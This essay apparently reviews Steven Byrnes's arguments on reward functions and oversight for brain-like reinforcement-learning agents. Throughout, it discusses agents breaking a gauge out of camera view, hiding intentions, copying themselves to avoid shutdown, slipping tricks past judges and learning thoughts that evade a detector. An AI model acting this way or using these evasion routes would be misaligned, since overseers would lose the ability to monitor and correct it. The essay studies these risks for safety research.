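Random checks are a stronger defence than a bigger camera penalty. If a person inspects the gauge after a share $q$ of the attempts in which it is out of view, breaking it out of view earns the agent $0.2-2q$ points on average, which is negative once $q$ is above 10 per cent. With a penalty of 200 points, checking one attempt in a thousand is enough to remove the gain. This works only if the agent cannot predict the checks and the inspector can recognise the damage.

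Byrnes discusses a similar measure called a honeypot, which is a staged opportunity to misbehave. He recommends honeypots as a test but doesn't think punishing an AI for falling for them would change its goals. He compares such an AI to a prisoner who has been caught and punished after several escape attempts. The punishments taught the prisoner which escapes fail but didn't make him want to stay, so if a riot leaves the front door open and a bus is waiting outside, he will still get on it.

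The comparison with a prisoner assumes part of what it is supposed to show, because the prisoner wanted to be free before anyone punished him, whereas an artificial agent gets its preferences from training. Byrnes answers that the agent would learn to like breaking rules from the violations that went unnoticed. His answer depends on how many violations go unnoticed and how widely the agent generalises from them, and no experiment has measured either for the kind of system he describes.

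Good behaviour during training won't settle whether language-based goals would hold for a much more capable learner. Redwood Research explains that different researchers have predicted that powerful AIs will pursue reward itself, follow a collection of habits that reward has shaped, or have an almost arbitrary long-term goal. They justify each prediction in the same way, by arguing that an AI with those motives would behave in ways that training rewards.

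### Correcting the reward as problems appear

Silver and Sutton propose letting users' feedback change a bad reward. Silver suggested in a DeepMind podcast, quoted by Byrnes in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, that adapting in this way might make AI safer than it is today, though he didn't claim to have the answers.

This plan wouldn't require the first reward to be right, and experience with current systems supports it. Developers train an agent, watch what it does, change the reward and try again. Popov and colleagues improved their Lego-stacking reward this way. Byrnes agrees that the method works and will keep working for a while.

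He objects that the plan only chooses among rewards that are all unsafe. He imagines a network that assigns weights to 100 measurements, such as company profits and the user's body mass index, and calls the possible results a "100-dimensional snake pit". A single measurement shows the problem. If a fitness tracker counts $x$ real steps and $y$ steps that come from attaching it to a paint shaker, the reward is

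$$r=w(x+y)$$

Any positive weight $w$ rewards shaking as much as walking, a negative weight penalizes walking, and a weight of zero removes the goal. User feedback can change $w$, but no value of $w$ gives the right reward.

Each independent measurement added to the reward makes cheating harder. For example, if the reward also requires a raised heart rate, the paint shaker won't be enough. Byrnes replies that an agent with enough power could force the user to exercise or to give good feedback. These examples don't prove that every combination of measurements fails, and he says in the same post that a good reward function probably exists.

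One reader objected that ordinary human feedback would prevent these cases. While the AI's values were forming, it would be too weak to force anyone to do anything, so it would learn that trying to force people is bad. Byrnes compared this to saying that a chess program can never learn to sacrifice its queen if it learns early on that losing the queen is bad. A powerful learner keeps exploring and revises what it learned when it was weaker.

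The reader thought the AI was more likely to learn a goal that matched the reward in training but differed from it elsewhere. Byrnes thinks that a system that keeps learning will usually correct such errors, because it gets a reward for whatever it has just done. The exceptions are actions it can't undo and options it deliberately never tries. The two disagree about which failure is more likely, but neither expects the plan to succeed with a very powerful system.

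Byrnes argues that repeated correction stops working when the agent can foresee it. Someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed brings lunch, and a skilled planner that expects its programmers to switch it off will prepare for that too. It might hide its intentions or copy itself. How soon a system will be able to do this reliably is uncertain, but programmers who depend on trial and error may get no warning, because an agent that hides its intentions well looks like one they have fixed.

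### Improving the judge along with the learner

In 2022 Paul Christiano, who helped develop training on human feedback, wrote that he was most optimistic about reinforcement learning with a reward function that gets smarter alongside the agent. The agent and the system judging it would both start out weak, so the agent would never have a large lead. Each trusted system could judge its successor, which would be less capable than the judge for much of its training. The judge could also spend more time on each decision.

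How fast the judge has to improve depends on how often it errs and how widely the agent searches. Suppose the judge misses each kind of trick with probability $m$, and the agent tries $N$ different kinds. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one trick gets through is

$$1-(1-m)^N\approx 1-e^{-mN}$$

If the judge has a 1 per cent chance of missing each trick, independently of the others, and the agent tries 100 tricks, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent. If the agent becomes able to try 1,000 tricks, the judge's miss rate has to fall to 0.1 per cent to keep that chance the same. Giving the judge the same general ability as the agent is therefore enough to stop the chance from rising only if the miss rate falls as fast as the number of tricks rises.

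Byrnes concedes that AI assistants could stop a comparably capable agent from moving far towards deception, which weakens one of his own arguments. But they won't catch everything, so the agent will still learn that violations are rewarded when they go undetected. The assistants may also prevent the agent from escaping, but Byrnes wants to know whether it would escape if it were certain of success. A builder who cares mainly about preventing harm may find it more useful to know whether the assistants can prevent an escape, as long as they remain reliable.

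The assistants may also be unreliable. If builders train them with the same kind of reward, they too may learn to hide violations. And a judge can pass on only the standards it has, so starting from today's models would carry over their flaws.

The commenter who raised the spider detector doubted that a judge always needs to match the learner. The part of the human brain that learns makes up about 90 per cent of its volume, and the part that Byrnes thinks supplies the reward makes up about 10 per cent, yet the smaller part shapes what people want. Byrnes replied that neither part is an agent with goals of its own, and that people do get round their built-in drives, for example by taking Ozempic to reduce their appetite. A small judge can evidently influence a far more complex learner, but the learner may still not do what the judge was meant to promote.

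### Fixed and updated judges

Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to come up with ideas, keep those that work and build on them indefinitely, as scientists do. Its concepts would change as it worked, so a judge that passed every test at first might be unable to interpret the plans the agent makes a year later.

He gives the example of an AI that has spent six months planning a new company. Its overseer wants to check one decision in every thousand. But each decision depends on what the AI has learned about the market, the staff and earlier mistakes, so the overseer can't evaluate a single decision without learning most of this too. Checking this sample could take almost as much work as redoing the project.

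A fixed judge also has trouble with words whose meaning depends on technology. Suppose an agent that runs a workshop invents an adhesive that holds a nut on a peg without a thread. A judge that has seen only threaded nuts may reject a sound joint, or accept one that will fail in hot weather, because its concept of "secure" doesn't cover adhesives.

Updating the judge can solve this if someone independent tests the joints. But if most of the judge's new information comes from the agent's reports, the agent can influence what counts as secure. Byrnes thinks this danger is inherent in supervision. The overseer has to learn the same new concepts and options as the agent, so anything in them that changes the agent's goals might change the overseer's too.

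Builders can test for part of this by keeping a set of old cases with agreed verdicts and running the judge on them after every update. If the judge starts to accept leaning nuts, its standard has become looser. But the old cases won't include the new adhesive, so people still have to decide how the standard applies to it.

Experiments support the need for updates. Jiang and colleagues got better results when they updated their video model on the improved robot's behaviour. That update dealt with facts about movement, which the real environment could correct. But nobody has used a system that keeps inventing new concepts to test whether years of learning would change a judge's standards.

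In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun proposed an agent that uses a world model to find actions with a low predicted cost. Designers build in one part of the cost, the intrinsic cost, and learning can't change it. A trainable critic predicts future intrinsic cost. The design doesn't need a language model to state the agent's goals.

This keeps the built-in standard from drifting, but designers have to get it right in advance. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes calls LeCun's analysis of these built-in objectives cursory and flawed, but credits him with having a proposal, since most researchers in the field don't offer one. He also explains that much depends on this small part of the program. Swapping the rewards for winning and losing in AlphaZero, a program that teaches itself board games, would make it as good at losing as it had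 been at winning.

LeCun has long argued that larger language models won't reach human-level intelligence, and Byrnes counts him among the few researchers who expect the field to return to reinforcement-learning agents. So the two agree on roughly what kind of system to prepare for, but they disagree on whether anyone knows what objectives to give it.

### Selecting a goal directly

Seth Herd proposes goal selection from learned knowledge, which would make one of the system's own concepts its goal and so avoid the contest between learner and judge. That concept needn't cover all of human values. Herd favours a modest goal, such as doing what the user means and checking with them, because people could then correct other mistakes later.

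Byrnes has proposed a version of this himself, but he has reservations about whether the goal would last. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), he writes that pausing updates to the agent's desires would protect the goal from a flawed reward, but the result would depend on what the agent happened to have learned by then, and someone would have to decide what the concept means in situations it has never covered. He considers stopping all such learning at once too crude and suggests pausing only some kinds of update.

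Byrnes also sketches an agent that rates each plan by how well it fits two concepts, "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control". The second concept applies to the whole course of the plan, so a plan that took control away from people and gave it back at the end would fit it badly, even if the final situation looked the same. He calls this an obviously stripped-down proposal.

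Finding the concepts inside a network is a large part of the difficulty. In the comments on the post, Byrnes remarked that descriptions of an AI's intended motives usually leave out which learned variables represent a human or an off switch. He added that anyone who could write a motive perfectly in code might not need a reward function.

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* reports that robot controllers built on pretrained models went to the place where an object used to be. This is a reason for caution, because a useful concept in the starting model can fail to guide the agent's actions. But the builders hadn't tried to connect the concept to the goal, so the experiment doesn't test Herd's method.

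### Rewards that depend on what the agent believes

In his own research, Byrnes looks for rewards that respond to an agent's thoughts as well as its behaviour, and he uses human compassion as his model. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away and nobody will ever find out what they did.

In the gauge example, such a reward would deduct 2 points whenever the arm's world model represented the gauge as broken. Breaking the gauge out of the camera's view would then yield $0.2-2=-1.8$ points instead of 0.2. The arm would gain nothing from blocking the camera, because its world model would still represent the gauge as broken.

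*Reward Function Design* uses the example of spiders to explain how a brain might do this. Evolution could build in a detector for visible spiders, but not for spiders that a person only knows are nearby. If the detector alone triggered the bad feeling about spiders, closing one's eyes would stop it as well as leaving the room would. Byrnes proposes that another part of the brain learns from visible spiders to recognise the thought of a spider, which then triggers the bad feeling too.

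In the case of compassion, he thinks this part learns only when another person is present. At other times it still responds to thoughts about people but doesn't update, so most people don't gradually learn that hurting absent friends is fine.

A well-known objection to rewarding an AI for its thoughts is that training a model against a detector of bad thoughts also trains it to have bad thoughts that the detector misses. Developers then can't rely on the detector to find out what the model is doing. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Zvi Mowshowitz, who both write about AI risk, have raised this objection. Byrnes fully agrees with them about language models in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026).

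He thinks a brain-like design could be different because it would store beliefs and desires separately. In a simple version, a list of numbers $\mathbf{b}$ represents what the agent believes a plan involves, and another list $\mathbf{w}$ represents how much it wants each of those things. The value of the plan is $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{b}$. After a reward $r$, a standard learning rule with step size $\eta$ would be

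$$\mathbf{w}\leftarrow\mathbf{w}+\eta\,(r-\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{b})\,\mathbf{b}$$

The reward can depend on $\mathbf{b}$, but it changes only $\mathbf{w}$. The beliefs change when the agent's predictions are wrong. If the agent breaks the gauge, the reward lowers the weight on breaking gauges but doesn't directly make the belief harder to detect. In a language model, however, the same training can change both the behaviour and the internal activity that the detector reads.

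Byrnes corrected this argument a week after publishing it, following a discussion with Rhys Gould. Suppose the agent already has two ways of thinking about a deceptive plan, and only one of them sets off the detector. If the other occurs by chance, the agent avoids the penalty and will think that way more often. The agent might also learn to avoid the detector gradually, through thoughts that set it off less and less. The leaning nut became common in the same way, except that here the selection acts on thoughts. Byrnes still considers the design less obviously doomed, because the reward can't directly create a way of thinking that escapes the detector.

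Compassion restrains many people even when nobody is watching, so rewards of this kind seem able to work in at least one kind of learner. But people also learn to avoid thoughts that upset them. Byrnes mentions compassion fatigue, in which someone shuts others out because feeling for them has become too hard. His account of how the brain produces compassion is also a hypothesis, and he says it needs much more experimental data.

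Engineers would also need a network whose beliefs and desires they can update separately. A commenter suggested gradient routing, a technique that limits which parts of a network each kind of training can change, but noted that it's unclear whether a network has separate parts for beliefs and desires. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends research in this area but acknowledges the fear that AI companies would adopt the results and damage their own tools for auditing models.

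Nobody has written the reward function itself, or knows how to write the human version, which Byrnes guesses would take dozens to hundreds of lines of code. A language model could in principle help by reading the agent's internal state and judging whether it represents harm to someone. The model would then apply its grasp of human concepts to the agent's beliefs as well as to what a camera shows. But the model could still misread those beliefs, and the agent would still gain from any misreading.
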